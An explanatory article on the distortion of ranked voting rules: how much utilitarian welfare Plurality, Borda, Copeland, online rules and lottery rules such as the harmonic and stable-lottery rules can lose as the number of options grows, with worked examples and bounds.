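# How much welfare rank-only voting can lose when there are many options

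## Rankings, hidden utilities and how the loss is measured

Most voting rules choose a winner by combining voters' rankings of the options. A ranking shows which of two options a voter prefers but not by how much, so a rule that uses only rankings can elect an option that half the voters barely prefer and the other half detest. Distortion, the usual measure of the resulting loss, is the worst-case ratio between the total benefit of the best option and that of the elected option. Computer scientists introduced the concept in 2006, and much of the research since then concerns how fast the loss grows with the number of options and what one has to assume or add to keep it small. The results apply wherever rankings stand in for preferences, including in elections, public budgets, recommender systems and the training of language models, for which developers collect people's comparisons between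 answers.

### Why the ballots are rankings

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which procedures can turn individual rankings into a single social ranking. He proved that with three or more options, no procedure meets all of the conditions described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). The procedure must work for any combination of individual rankings and always produce an ordering. If everybody prefers x to y, the social ranking must put x above y. No single person's preferences may always prevail. The social comparison of x with y may depend only on how people rank those two.

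Deciding each pair of options by majority, for instance, does not always produce an ordering. Suppose three voters rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. Majorities of two to one put A above B, B above C, and C above A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785, and Arrow's theorem generalises the problem to every procedure that works from rankings.

Arrow deliberately left out the strength of preferences. He saw "no sense to add the utility of one individual" to the utility of another. He thought that even if someone could measure how strongly each person feels, nobody could say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another's opposite preference. Economists had held similar views for some time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* names Vilfredo Pareto, Lionel Robbins, John Hicks and Paul Samuelson among the influences on him. Theorists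 who accept this view compare voting rules by the conditions, or axioms, that each rule satisfies. Amartya Sen disagreed, and argued that a planner may be justified in using measures of welfare that can be compared between people, as well as rankings. The economists Blackorby and Bossert regard this richer information as the most promising way out of Arrow's result.

Another reason to ask people for rankings is that they are easier to obtain than numerical utilities. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, point out that most people find it hard to attach precise numbers to options but fairly easy to put them in order. Observed choices also often show the order of people's preferences but not their strength. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, add that voters may not know these numbers themselves.

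If Arrow was right that sums of utility mean nothing, a voting rule has no hidden total to lose. But if the obstacle is only practical, the totals exist and the ballots leave them out. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein started from the practical view in 2006. They had in mind software agents that can compute an exact value for every option but make joint decisions by an ordinary ranked vote. The agents' rankings leave out these values, and Procaccia and Rosenschein wanted to know how much total value could be lost as a result.

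Boutilier and colleagues applied the same idea to people. They explicitly assume that voters have numerical utilities, that these utilities can be compared between voters, and that the goal is to maximize their sum. They concede that none of these assumptions holds in every setting. The standard theory of individual utility derives a person's utilities from the gambles she would accept, and it offers little basis for comparing them with anyone else's.

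### The definition

Let n be the number of voters and m the number of options, or alternatives. Voter i has a utility u_i(x) for each option x, a number that is zero or more. The utilitarian welfare of an option is the sum of all voters' utilities for it:

W(x) = u_1(x) + u_2(x) + ... + u_n(x)

An ordinal rule takes only the rankings as input. A set of utilities fits a set of rankings if no voter gives an option more utility than one she ranks above it. Utilities can be tied, but even a completely indifferent voter submits a ranking, in an arbitrary order.

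The distortion of a rule f on a given set of rankings R is the worst ratio over all utilities that fit R:

distortion of f on R = the largest value of [ max W(x) over all options x ] / W(f(R))

A rule's distortion is the largest of these values over every possible R with m options and any number of voters, and 1 is a perfect score.

Voters submit rankings, the rule picks a winner, and then an imaginary adversary chooses any utilities consistent with the rankings. The adversary cannot change the winner, because the rankings are already fixed. The final step is to find the rankings that produce the largest loss. Boutilier and colleagues leave out this step and look for a rule that does as well as possible on each set of rankings separately, because a rule can match the best possible overall figure and still lose much more than necessary on many sets of rankings.

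A lottery rule gives each option a probability, and its welfare is the expected welfare of the option drawn. In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024) give an example in which three voters rank three options 1-2-3, 2-1-3 and 1-3-2. Their lottery picks option 1 with probability 1/2 and each of the other two with probability 1/4. Under one set of utilities consistent with these rankings, the best option has about 1.23 times the lottery's expected welfare. Under another set, it has 1.91 times. This is the highest ratio possible when each voter's utilities add up to 1, so the lottery's distortion on these rankings is 1.91. The best lottery for the same rankings has a distortion of about 1.54.

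### Two options, half the voters each

The simplest example, from Anshelevich and colleagues, has two options, a and b. Half the voters rank a first and half rank b first, so the rankings give no reason to choose one over the other. Suppose the rule elects a, but a's supporters are nearly indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each option, while b's supporters care only about b, with a utility of 0 for a and 1 for b.

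| | Utility for a | Utility for b |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the n/2 voters who rank a first | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each of the n/2 voters who rank b first | 0 | 1 |
| Welfare | n/4 | 3n/4 |

Electing a yields n/4 and electing b would have yielded 3n/4, so the ratio is 3.

With two options and majority rule, the loser's welfare is at most three times the winner's, provided each voter's two utilities add up to 1. At least half of the n voters rank the winner first, and each of them must value it at 1/2 or more, so its welfare is at least n/4. The two welfares add up to n, so the loser's is at most 3n/4. A larger majority lowers the maximum ratio. If 60% of voters rank a first, a's welfare is at least 0.3n and the ratio is at most 7/3.

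### Putting voters on a common scale

The example relied on utilities that add up to 1. Without some such restriction, the measure is not useful. A single voter could value her favourite at a million while everyone else's utilities stay below one, and any rule that elects something else would then lose almost all the available welfare. Choosing the winner by lottery helps only a little. Boutilier and colleagues consider rankings of m options in which every option is somebody's first choice. Some option must then have a probability of at most 1/m of winning, and if its one supporter values it enormously, the lottery's expected welfare is at most about 1/m of the maximum. Drawing an option uniformly at random, ignoring the ballots, already guarantees 1/m. Ebadian and colleagues call this case degenerate because the rankings add almost nothing to a random draw.

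Researchers therefore put every voter on a common scale, usually one of three:

- Unit-sum utilities: each voter's utilities over all m options add up to 1.
- Unit-range utilities: each voter's highest utility is 1. Some definitions also fix the lowest at 0, but Ebadian and colleagues do not require it.
- Approval utilities: every utility is either 0 or 1, with at least one 1 per voter.

Unit-sum is the most common choice. Boutilier and colleagues defend it because it gives each voter the same number of points to distribute, so nobody counts for more because her numbers are larger. Whether such points are a fair basis for comparing people is contested.

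Distortion depends on the choice of scale. On the unit-range scale, the indifferent voters in the two-option example have utilities of 1 and 1, and b's supporters have 0 and 1. Electing a now yields total welfare of n/2 and electing b yields n, so the ratio falls from 3 to 2. If the definition also fixes every voter's lowest utility at 0, voters can't be indifferent between the two options. Each voter then adds 1 to her favourite, so majority rule always elects the option with the most welfare and its distortion is 1. The same ballots and rule can therefore give a distortion of 3, 2 or 1, depending on how the analyst scales the utilities of nearly indifferent voters, so a distortion figure means little without the scale.

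### How the loss grows with the number of options

Most results in this field describe how distortion grows with m and ignore constant factors. "Order m" means that, for large m, the distortion stays between two fixed multiples of m. Doubling the number of options multiplies the worst-case loss by roughly 2 if the distortion is of order m, 4 if it is of order m squared, and 1.4 if it is of order square root of m. Papers write Θ(m) for "order m", O(m) for "at most order m" and Ω(m) for "at least order m".

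| Growth | m = 4 | m = 25 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of m | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| m | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| m squared | 16 | 625 | 10,000 |

These are rates of growth, and the actual distortion may be several times larger or smaller than the figure in the table.

The two-option example extends to m options. Half the voters again rank a first and half rank b first, with the other options below in any order, and the rule elects a. Boutilier and colleagues, who credit the observation to Procaccia and Rosenschein, suppose that a's supporters value all m options equally, at 1/m each, while b's supporters value only b. The welfare of a is then n/(2m), and the welfare of b is n/2 + n/(2m), which is m + 1 times as much. The ratio is 3 with two options and 101 with a hundred. It grows even though the voters still split evenly between a and b, because a's supporters can spread their points over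 more options, so a first place guarantees less.

### Three standard rules on one set of ballots

Three rules recur throughout the literature, and *Computational Voting Theory* (Procaccia, 2008) defines all three compactly. Plurality elects the option with the most first places. Borda gives a voter's first choice m − 1 points, her second m − 2, and so on down to 0, and elects the option with the highest total, which is also the one with the best average rank. Copeland compares the options two at a time by majority and elects the one that wins the most comparisons.

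Here are seven voters and four options, arranged so that the rules disagree.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | b | c | d |
| 1 | a | c | d | b |
| 2 | b | c | d | a |
| 2 | c | d | b | a |

Plurality elects a, which has three first-place votes to two each for b and c. Borda elects c, which has 14 points to 12 for b, 9 for a and 7 for d. Copeland elects b, which beats each of the others by four votes to three.

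With these same ballots, any of the three options can have the highest total utility. Under unit-sum utilities, option a has the highest total if every voter cares only about her first choice. Option c does if every voter splits her utility equally between her top two. Option b does if the two voters in the first row split their utility between a and b while the rest care only about their first choice.

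The three voters who rank a first must each value it at 1/4 or more, so a's welfare is at least 3/4. In the worst case for a, those three are indifferent among all four options, the voters in the third row split their points equally between b and c, and those in the last row care only about c. Option c then has a welfare of 3.75, five times that of a, so the distortion of choosing a is 5. Options b and c have only two first places each, so each is guaranteed a welfare of only 1/2, and the distortion of choosing either is 7.

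So Plurality's winner has the lowest distortion here, although a majority prefers each of the other options to it. This is because, on the unit-sum scale, a first place guarantees an option at least 1/m of a voter's points, while a second place guarantees nothing, since the voter may have given every point to her favourite. Many people would still call option a the worst of the three winners, and distortion gives no reason to think them wrong about any actual vote, because it only bounds the worst case. A distortion of 5 means that the best option never has more than five times the winner's welfare on these ballots. A typical vote may lose much less, or nothing. The utilities that produce the 5 are contrived, since they make every supporter of option a indifferent among all the options. Boutilier and colleagues call their worst-case model the least practical of the three they study. In the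 other two, they assume a probability distribution over utilities, or sample from one, and look for the rule with the highest expected welfare.

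## Choosing one winner without chance, 2006 to 2026

A deterministic rule must choose one winner using only the rankings. On the unit-sum scale, that winner is guaranteed welfare only from the voters who rank it first, at least 1/m from each.

### Electing an option nobody ranks first

A rule has unbounded distortion if, on even one set of ballots, it elects an option that no voter ranks first. The adversary can then put each voter's whole utility on her first choice. These utilities fit the rankings and give the winner zero welfare but some other option positive welfare, so the ratio has no finite bound. Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2017) point out in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* that this follows from their exact formula for distortion.

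Borda makes such a choice on these ballots:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n/2 | a | b | d | c |
| n/2 | c | b | d | a |

Option b gets 2 points from every voter, for a total of 2n. Options a and c each get 3 points from half the voters and none from the rest, for a total of 1.5n each, and d gets n. Borda therefore elects b. If voters care only about their first choices, a and c each have a welfare of n/2 and b has none.

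The loss can be very large even if b is worth a little to everyone. If each voter values her first choice at 0.99 and b at 0.01, the welfare of a is 49.5 times that of b. With values of 0.999 and 0.001, the ratio is almost 500.

Anshelevich and colleagues credit the result on Borda to Procaccia and Rosenschein's *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (2006). Procaccia and Rosenschein also studied a version in which utilities must follow a specific structure. Under that strong assumption, the distortion of most prominent rules grows only linearly with the number of options, m, and Plurality's is m − 1.

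Copeland fails for the same reason as Borda. On the ballots above, b beats d and ties with a and c, while no other option wins a contest, so b has the most wins. Some versions of Copeland break ties by a fixed order and may elect a different option here, but a small change to the ballots removes the ties. Let a third of the voters rank a first, a third c and a third d, and let everyone rank b second. Then b beats each of the others by two to one, which makes it a Condorcet winner, an option that wins all its majority contests. Copeland always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists, which is part of its appeal. Any rule that does so elects b here and therefore has unbounded distortion.

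Electing b may also be the best choice. If every voter in this example splits her utility equally between her top two options, b has a welfare of n/2 and each of the others has n/6. A rule that does not elect b avoids an unlimited loss under one set of utilities but loses two-thirds of the available welfare under another.

### Plurality's guarantee

Plurality always elects an option with some first places, which is enough for a finite bound. Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010), in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, derive it in three steps:

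1. The n voters divide their first places among m options, so the option with the most has at least n/m of them.
2. Each of those voters values the winner at 1/m or more, so its welfare is at least n/m × 1/m = n/m².
3. No voter values any option at more than 1, so no option's welfare exceeds n.

The ratio is therefore at most n / (n/m²) = m². With ten options, the best has at most 100 times the welfare of Plurality's winner.

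Caragiannis and Procaccia had cooperating machines in mind, such as rovers on Mars that must agree on a plan. With a million possible plans and utilities on a scale of one to a million, a rover would need about 20 million bits to report all its utilities, but only 20 to name a single plan. Since the rovers follow instructions, a designer could tell them to vote for something other than their favourite. Caragiannis and Procaccia proved that no fixed instruction for turning a rover's utilities into one vote improves on order m².

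Their proof uses rovers that value two plans at 1/2 each and all others at zero. The instruction must make such a rover vote for one of its two plans. Otherwise, a fleet of identical rovers could elect a plan worth nothing to any of them. Under any such instruction, some plan a loses the vote in at least half of its possible pairings. The adversary fills most of the fleet with rovers that value a and one of the plans that a loses to. Each of these rovers votes for the other plan, so a gets no votes, although its welfare is at least n/6. The winner can be a plan whose supporters spread their utility over about half of all the plans, with a welfare of at most 8n/m².

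The bound of m² is simple but rather loose. Caragiannis and colleagues give the exact distortion of electing an option x on any set of ballots:

distortion = 1 + m × S / F

Here F is the number of voters who rank x first. Each rival option y gets a total from the voters who prefer y to x: 1 from each who ranks y first, 1/2 from each who ranks it second, 1/3 from each who ranks it third, and so on. S is the largest of these totals.

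The formula follows from the adversary's best choice of utilities for a given x and y:

- Voters who rank x first value all m options equally, at 1/m.
- Voters who prefer y to x divide their utility equally among y and everything they rank above it, and give x nothing.
- All other voters put everything on their first choice, which is neither x nor y.

The welfare of x is then F/m and the welfare of y is F/m + S. Dividing y's welfare by x's gives the formula.

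For Plurality's winner, S is at most n/2. Each voter who ranks a rival first can add up to one point to S, but there are no more of these voters than voters who rank the winner first, and the latter add nothing. The remaining voters add at most 1/2 each. Since F is at least n/m, Plurality's distortion is at most 1 + m²/2, or 51 with ten options.

### Why other deterministic rules cannot do much better

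Plurality ignores everything below the first line of the ballot, so one might expect a rule that reads whole rankings to do far better. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule improves on order m². Anshelevich and colleagues illustrate the argument with ballots that look like this when there are ten options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Four groups of n/8 | p1, p2, p3 or p4, one per group | q |
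| Four groups of n/8 | p5, p6, p7 or p8, one per group | r |

The remaining options may follow in any order. Nobody ranks q or r first, so a rule that elects either of them has unbounded distortion on these ballots. Suppose the rule elects p1 instead. The adversary makes p1's supporters indifferent among all ten options, so p1 gets 1/10 from each of n/8 voters and its welfare is n/80. The n/2 voters who rank r second split their utility equally between their top two options, and everyone else values only their first choice. Option r gets n/4 from the voters who rank it second and n/80 from p1's supporters, so its welfare is 21n/80, which is 21 times that of p1.

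The same argument works if the rule elects any of the other seven first choices, with q replacing r for p5 to p8. So with ten options, any deterministic rule can lose a factor of at least 21.

Shah's lecture slides, *Distortion*, use even simpler ballots and give a higher figure. Nine of the ten options have n/9 first places each, and every voter ranks the tenth option second. A rule that elects the tenth option risks an unlimited loss. If the rule elects any other option, the voters who rank the winner first may be indifferent among all ten options, while all other voters split their utility equally between their top two. The winner's welfare is then n/90 and the tenth option's is 41n/90, a ratio of 41.

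For m options, the formula gives 1 + m(m − 2)/2 on ballots of this kind, while Plurality guarantees 1 + m²/2. The lowest distortion that any deterministic rule can guarantee lies between these two figures, which are 41 and 51 for ten options and 4,901 and 5,001 for a hundred. With a hundred options, a deterministic rule that uses full rankings could therefore lower Plurality's worst case by at most about 2%.

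The option everyone ranks second could be a compromise that nearly everyone likes, or it could be worthless to everyone, and the ballots would be the same. So a deterministic rule with a finite guarantee has to pass over that option, even when it is a good compromise, and elect one that only a ninth of the voters rank first.

### Similar options that split the vote

This puts Plurality ahead of rules that most voting theorists consider better. Distortion barely penalises Plurality's best-known fault, the spoiler effect, in which similar options divide their supporters and a less popular option wins.

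This example has 100 voters, an option a, and one or more similar options b1, b2 and so on. Of the voters, 34 rank a first and b1 second. The other 66 rank a last and split their first places equally among the b options. Those of the 66 who don't rank b1 first rank it second. The last two columns below come from Caragiannis and colleagues' formula.

| Number of b options | First places for b1 | Distortion of electing a | Distortion of electing b1 |
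|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 33 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 22 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 11 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

Borda and Copeland elect b1 in every row. Plurality elects b1 when it is the only b option, and a when there are two or more. A rule that elects the option with the lowest distortion on the given ballots still elects b1 when there are two b options. With three or more, it also elects a, which 66 of the 100 voters rank last.

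The 22.6 in the last row depends on odd assumptions. The 11 supporters of b1 must value all seven options equally, including the one they rank last, and the 55 other voters who prefer b1 to a must see no value in b1. If the b options really are similar, people who like one should like the others.

Even if they do, b1 still has lower welfare than a on the unit-sum scale. A voter who likes six options equally and dislikes a can give each of the six only 1/6, so the 66 voters give b1 a welfare of 66/6 = 11, against 34 for a. On the unit-range scale, where a voter's highest utility is 1, the same 66 voters would give b1 a welfare of 66. Part of the spoiler effect therefore comes from the choice of scale, even before considering the worst case.

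In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) regard Plurality's favourable result as a problem for the theory. Plurality discards most of the information in a ranking but still achieves the optimal order of distortion, while Copeland and Borda, which have much stronger axiomatic support, have unbounded distortion. They think such counterintuitive results have limited the influence of distortion on the design of real voting systems. They trace the problem to the assumption that rankings follow utilities exactly, and show that Borda and Copeland do better than Plurality when rankings are noisy.

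Defenders of the measure accept a large distortion in exchange for a guarantee that assumes very little about voters. In a reading list on the subject, Anshelevich and colleagues describe the outcome with the lowest distortion as the best choice given the available information. Shah says that the distortion value may be less useful than knowing which option minimises it, since for some sets of ballots every option has a high distortion. He also notes that Plurality's distortion is optimal only in its rate of growth, and that a computer can easily find the option with the lowest distortion for each set of ballots.

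Alipour and Goyal describe another rule besides Plurality that achieves a guarantee of order m², called Pruned Plurality Veto. The rule first removes options whose share of first places falls below a cut-off proportional to 1/m. Each voter then places a token on her favourite remaining option. The voters then take turns removing a token from the option they like least among those that still have one, and the option with the last token wins.

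The cut-off secures the utilitarian guarantee. Suppose a rule removes every option with fewer than n/(2m) first places, which is half the average. Every remaining option then has a welfare of at least n/(2m²), so the distortion is at most 2m² whichever of them the rule chooses. Borda and Copeland would also have a finite guarantee if they chose only from these options. With ten options, the cut-off excludes only those with less than 5% of first places. In the last row of the table above, the cut-off is about seven votes, so b1 remains and both rules would still elect it.

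The critics are therefore right that a ranking of the standard rules by distortion is a poor guide for anyone designing an election. But Borda and Copeland have unbounded distortion only because they sometimes elect an option that almost no voters rank first, and a small change to either rule prevents that.

Part of the difficulty also comes from measuring the loss as a ratio. Caragiannis and colleagues propose using regret instead, the largest possible difference between the best option's welfare and the winner's, divided by the number of voters (S/n in the notation above). Plurality's regret is never more than 1/2, however many options there are, and no deterministic rule can guarantee less. Plurality's distortion therefore grows because it divides by the winner's guaranteed welfare, which shrinks as options are added, while the worst-case loss per voter stays the same. With six b options,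 the regret is 0.385 for electing a and 0.34 for electing b1, so a rule that minimises regret elects b1.

In a study of how to choose several winners at once, Caragiannis and colleagues compared voting rules on synthetic and real data. On average, the rule that minimises worst-case regret did better than both the rule that minimises worst-case distortion and the well-known rules they tested, even when they measured the results by distortion. They then used the regret rule on RoboVote, a free website for group decisions.

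### Options that arrive one at a time

All of these results assume that voters see every option before the rule chooses, but a hiring committee often can't wait that long. In *Distortion in Online Voting*, Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) study a fixed group of voters who consider options one at a time. After each option arrives, the voters rank everything they have seen so far, and the rule either keeps its current choice or replaces it with the new option. It can never return to a rejected option. In the classic secretary problem, by contrast, the employer cannot replace a candidate after accepting one.

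The loss now depends on the number of voters, n, as well as the number of options, m. If n is a power of two and m is at least log₂ n + 2, every deterministic rule has a distortion of at least (2/3)m(n − 1/2).

The proof shows how an adversary can repeatedly reduce support for whatever option the rule holds. Suppose there are 16 voters and six options. Eight voters prefer the first option and eight the second, and the rule keeps, say, the first. A third option then arrives, which four of the first option's eight supporters rank first and everyone else ranks last. Whether the rule keeps the first option or switches to the third, it now holds an option with four first places. The fourth arrival reduces this to two, and the fifth to one. The last supporter then ranks the sixth option first, and everyone else ranks it last.

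The rule has to switch to the sixth option because its current choice has no first places left. But the sixth option's only supporter may be indifferent among all six options, in which case the sixth option's welfare is 1/6. The second option, which the rule rejected at the start, still has eight first places. It can have a welfare of 8 from those voters plus at least 7/3 from seven of the others, which is at least 62 times the winner's welfare.

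Ghasemi and colleagues also give a rule that nearly matches this limit, with a distortion of at most (2/3)m(n + 1/4). The rule switches to a newcomer if no voter still ranks the current choice first, or if the newcomer is ranked first by at least as many voters as the current choice and by at least a third of all voters.

| Voters | Options | All at once: Plurality's upper bound | One at a time: best possible guarantee |
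|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 19 | between 62 and 65 |
| 64 | 8 | 33 | between 338 and 343 |
| 1,024 | 12 | 73 | between 8,188 and 8,194 |

With fewer options, the adversary runs out of arrivals before it can reduce the winner's support to one voter. For this case, when m is at most log₂ n + 1, Ghasemi and colleagues give a separate lower bound of m × 2^(m−2) + 1, which no longer depends on the number of voters. The bound is 3 for two options, 7 for three, 17 for four and 41 for five, more than doubling with each additional option. With all five options available from the start, Plurality would have guaranteed 13.5.

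These figures assume that the options arrive in the worst possible order. A random order is probably closer to what most hiring committees face, but Ghasemi and colleagues leave open how much it would help. They show that a lottery can avoid the extra loss even in the worst order, provided the order is fixed before any of the lottery's draws. One lottery rule designed for options available all at once keeps its original limit on the loss, which grows only slightly faster than the square root of m.

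## Choosing by lottery, 2012 to 2026

Under a deterministic rule, the adversary knows which option will win and can pick utilities that make it a bad choice. Under a lottery rule, the adversary knows only each option's probability of winning. To create a loss, the adversary has to make some option valuable, and the lottery may have given that option a reasonable chance of winning.

In the two-option example with evenly split voters, electing either option can lose a factor of 3. Tossing a fair coin reduces that factor to 1.5, because the expected welfare is the average of n/4 and 3n/4 whichever option is better. A biased coin does worse in the worst case, where the less likely option is the more valuable one.

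On the unit-sum scale, even a lottery that ignores the ballots does well by this measure. A blind draw, in which every option has the same chance, gives each voter an expected utility of exactly 1/m, so it loses at most a factor of m. With a hundred options, that factor is 100, against at least 4,901 for any deterministic rule. The blind draw does worst when all voters rank the same option first and place no value on the others, a case in which Plurality picks the best option. Few people would choose the blind draw on these grounds, but its result shows how heavily a worst-case measure favors hedging.

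The figures for lotteries are also averages over the draw. After the coin toss, the voters get either a or b, and in the example one of these is three times as good as the other. A group that makes many small decisions can expect results close to the average, but a group that decides once, say on the rules an AI model should follow, gets a single draw. Ebadian and colleagues mention that the probabilities can also be read as shares of a budget or of time, which leaves nothing to chance.

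*The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) assumes that utilities are drawn from a probability distribution rather than chosen by an adversary. It proves that for every lottery rule, some deterministic rule does at least as well in expectation, because a lottery's expected result is a weighted average of the options' expected results and cannot exceed the largest of them. The case for a lottery therefore depends on wanting protection against the worst-case utilities or having no idea which utilities are likely.

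### The square-root limit

Boutilier and colleagues proved that no lottery can keep the loss below order square root of m on the unit-sum scale, where m is the number of options. Suppose there are 100 options and the voters form ten equal groups, each with a different first choice. The rest of the rankings can be anything. The ten favourites' chances of winning add up to at most 1, so at least one of them wins with probability 1/10 or less. In the worst case, that favourite's supporters value only that option, and everyone else is indifferent among all 100 options.

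| | Share of voters | Utility for the neglected favourite | Utility for any other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its supporters | 1/10 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 9/10 | 1/100 | 1/100 |
| Average over all voters | | 0.109 | 0.009 |

The lottery's expected welfare per voter is at most 1/10 × 0.109 + 9/10 × 0.009 = 0.019. The neglected favourite would have given 0.109, about 5.7 times as much.

Ten groups is close to the most damaging number. With five groups, the least likely favourite can have a probability of 1/5, and the ratio falls to 4.3. With twenty, that favourite has so few supporters that the small utilities of the indifferent voters matter more, and the ratio is 5.0. For m options, the loss is greatest with roughly √m groups, and is then at least √m/2. Boutilier and colleagues published the bound as √m/3, and Ebadian and colleagues noticed that the same proof gives √m/2.

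### The harmonic rule

Boutilier and colleagues also proposed a simple lottery that comes close to this limit. Each voter gives 1 point to her first choice, 1/2 to her second, 1/3 to her third, and so on down to 1/m. The rule then tosses a coin. On heads it draws an option with probability proportional to its points, and on tails it draws one blindly. Since each voter hands out H = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m points in total, the probability of option x is

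1/(2m) + (points of x) / (2nH)

On the seven ballots used to compare Plurality, Borda and Copeland, this lottery gives a, b and c each a 26% to 27% chance of winning and d a 21% chance. Its distortion on those ballots is about 2.25, compared with 5 for the best single winner. Ignoring the ballots and giving all four options equal chances would have a distortion of 2.38, so most of the improvement comes from choosing at random rather than from using the ballots.

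The points are useful because they cap utilities. If a voter ranks x in third place, she values at least two other options as highly as x, so on the unit-sum scale x is worth at most 1/3 to her. The welfare of any option is therefore no more than its points. The proof of the guarantee considers the best option x and sets a threshold of n√(H/m) points:

- If x has at least this many points, the rule elects it with a probability of at least 1/(2√(mH)), so the loss is at most a factor of 2√(mH).
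- If x has fewer points, its welfare is below n√(H/m). The blind half of the rule alone is worth n/(2m), so the ratio is again at most 2√(mH).

H grows like log m, so the guarantee is of order √(m log m). With 100 options, H is about 5.2 and the loss is at most a factor of 45.6.

The logarithm comes from the points that voters give to options they care little about. With 100 options, about 44% of all points go to eleventh places and below. Ebadian and colleagues give a family of ballots for which this lowers welfare. With 100 options and 99 voters, everyone ranks the same option x third, and the other options rotate through the remaining places. If each voter splits her utility equally among her top three, x has a welfare of 33 and every other option has 2/3. The rule elects x with a probability of less than 4%, and its expected welfare is about 1/18 of x's.

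### Why the harmonic rule rewards honest ballots

All these guarantees are based on the rankings that voters submit, so if some voters misreport, the guarantees may not hold for voters' actual welfare. Under Plurality, a supporter of an option with little chance of winning has an obvious reason to misreport, since she is more likely to affect the result by voting for whichever of the two front-runners she prefers.

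The harmonic rule gives no voter a reason to misreport her preferences. Drawing an option in proportion to its points is the same as drawing a voter at random and then taking her first choice with probability 1/H, her second with probability 1/(2H), her third with probability 1/(3H), and so on. A voter's ballot matters only if the rule draws it, and because higher places have larger probabilities, she does best by ranking the options in her true order of preference. The blind half of the rule does not use the ballots at all. Voting theorists call a rule strategyproof when no voter can raise her expected utility by misreporting.

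Salvador Barberà showed in 1978 that any strategyproof lottery that treats all voters alike and all options alike must be a mixture of two procedures. One draws a voter at random and then a place on her ballot, where a lower place is never more likely to be drawn than a higher one. The other draws two options at random and picks between them with a probability that depends on how many voters prefer each. Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh used this result in 2018 to prove that no strategyproof rule can improve on order square root of m log m for unit-sum utilities. The harmonic rule therefore has the best growth rate of any strategyproof rule, and any lottery that reaches order square root of m must sometimes reward a dishonest ballot.

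### The stable lottery rule

For several years it was unclear whether any lottery could reach the square-root limit. Boutilier and colleagues had an intricate rule that missed it by a factor of the iterated logarithm of m, which is the number of times one must take a logarithm before the result drops to 1 or less. With logarithms to base 2, this is 4 for 65,536 options. Ebadian and colleagues reached the limit in 2022 with a rule that uses ideas from the theory of electing committees.

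They start by observing that a lottery risks losing a lot of welfare when it gives little probability to the options that a sizeable group ranks highly, since that group may care a great deal while everyone else is indifferent. The ten groups in the lower bound create this situation. A lottery should therefore spread its probability over a set of options in which most voters find something they like.

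Their rule works as follows:

1. Toss a fair coin. On tails, draw any of the m options blindly.
2. On heads, draw a committee of √m options from a "stable lottery" over committees.
3. Pick a member of that committee at random.

A lottery over committees of k options is stable if, for every option, the expected share of voters who prefer it to every committee member is below 1/k. With 100 options the committee has ten members, and on average fewer than a tenth of the voters prefer any given option to all ten.

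Such a lottery always exists, although for some ballots no single committee passes the corresponding test. Cheng and colleagues published a proof in 2020 that treats the problem as a game. One player names a committee, the other names a challenger x, and the challenger's score is the number of voters who prefer x to the whole committee. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the best average score the challenger's player can secure is the same whichever player has to reveal a strategy first. So suppose the challenger's player goes first and announces the probability of picking each x. The other player can then fill the committee with k independent draws from the same distribution. For any voter, x is one of k + 1 such draws, and the chance that she strictly prefers it to the other k is at most 1/(k + 1). The expected score is therefore at most n/(k + 1), which is below n/k. A computer can find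 a stable lottery in a reasonable time by playing this game repeatedly and adjusting the strategies.

The guarantee follows in a few lines. Let x be the best option and W its welfare.

1. Voters who do not prefer x to the whole committee value at least one member as highly as x. On average, fewer than n/√m voters are left over, and each of them values x at 1 or less. The members' welfare, added together, is therefore on average more than W − n/√m.
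2. A random member has 1/√m of this total, which is more than W/√m − n/m.
3. The blind draw is worth at least n/m.
4. The rule does each of these half the time, so its expected welfare is more than ½ (W/√m − n/m + n/m) = W/(2√m).

The loss is therefore at most a factor of 2√m. The blind draw makes up exactly for the voters whom the committee fails to represent.

| Worst-case loss, unit-sum utilities | 25 options | 100 options | 10,000 options |
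|---|---|---|---|
| Any deterministic rule, at least | 288.5 | 4,901 | about 50 million |
| Blind draw | 25 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Harmonic rule, at most | 19.5 | 45.6 | 626 |
| Stable lottery rule, at most | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Any lottery, at least | 2.5 | 5 | 50 |

The two "at most" rows come from proofs that use loose estimates in places, so the true figures may be lower. No lottery can improve on the stable lottery rule's 2√m by more than a factor of 4.

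The rule is awkward to use with real voters because half the time it draws blindly and may elect an option that everyone ranks last. Ebadian and colleagues point out two remedies. First, the blind draw can have any fixed probability, even 1 in 10,000, and the loss will still grow like √m, though with a larger constant. Second, if every voter prefers y to x, the rule can move all of x's probability to y, which never increases the distortion.

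### How much depends on the scale

The proof requires only that no voter values an option at more than 1 and that each voter's utilities add up to at least 1. Unit-sum, unit-range and approval utilities all meet both conditions. The stable lottery rule therefore guarantees 2√m on all three scales, which matters because nobody can tell from the ballots which scale is right.

The loss from a lottery still grows with the square root when utilities are scaled differently. Suppose 100 voters form ten groups of ten. Each voter has a different first choice, and the members of each group share a second choice, which makes 110 options. The lottery must give some group's second choice a probability of at most 1/10. If the members of that group approve of their top two options and all other voters approve only of their first, this second choice has a welfare of 10 and every other option has at most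 1. The lottery's expected welfare is then at most 1.9, less than a fifth of what the best option provides.

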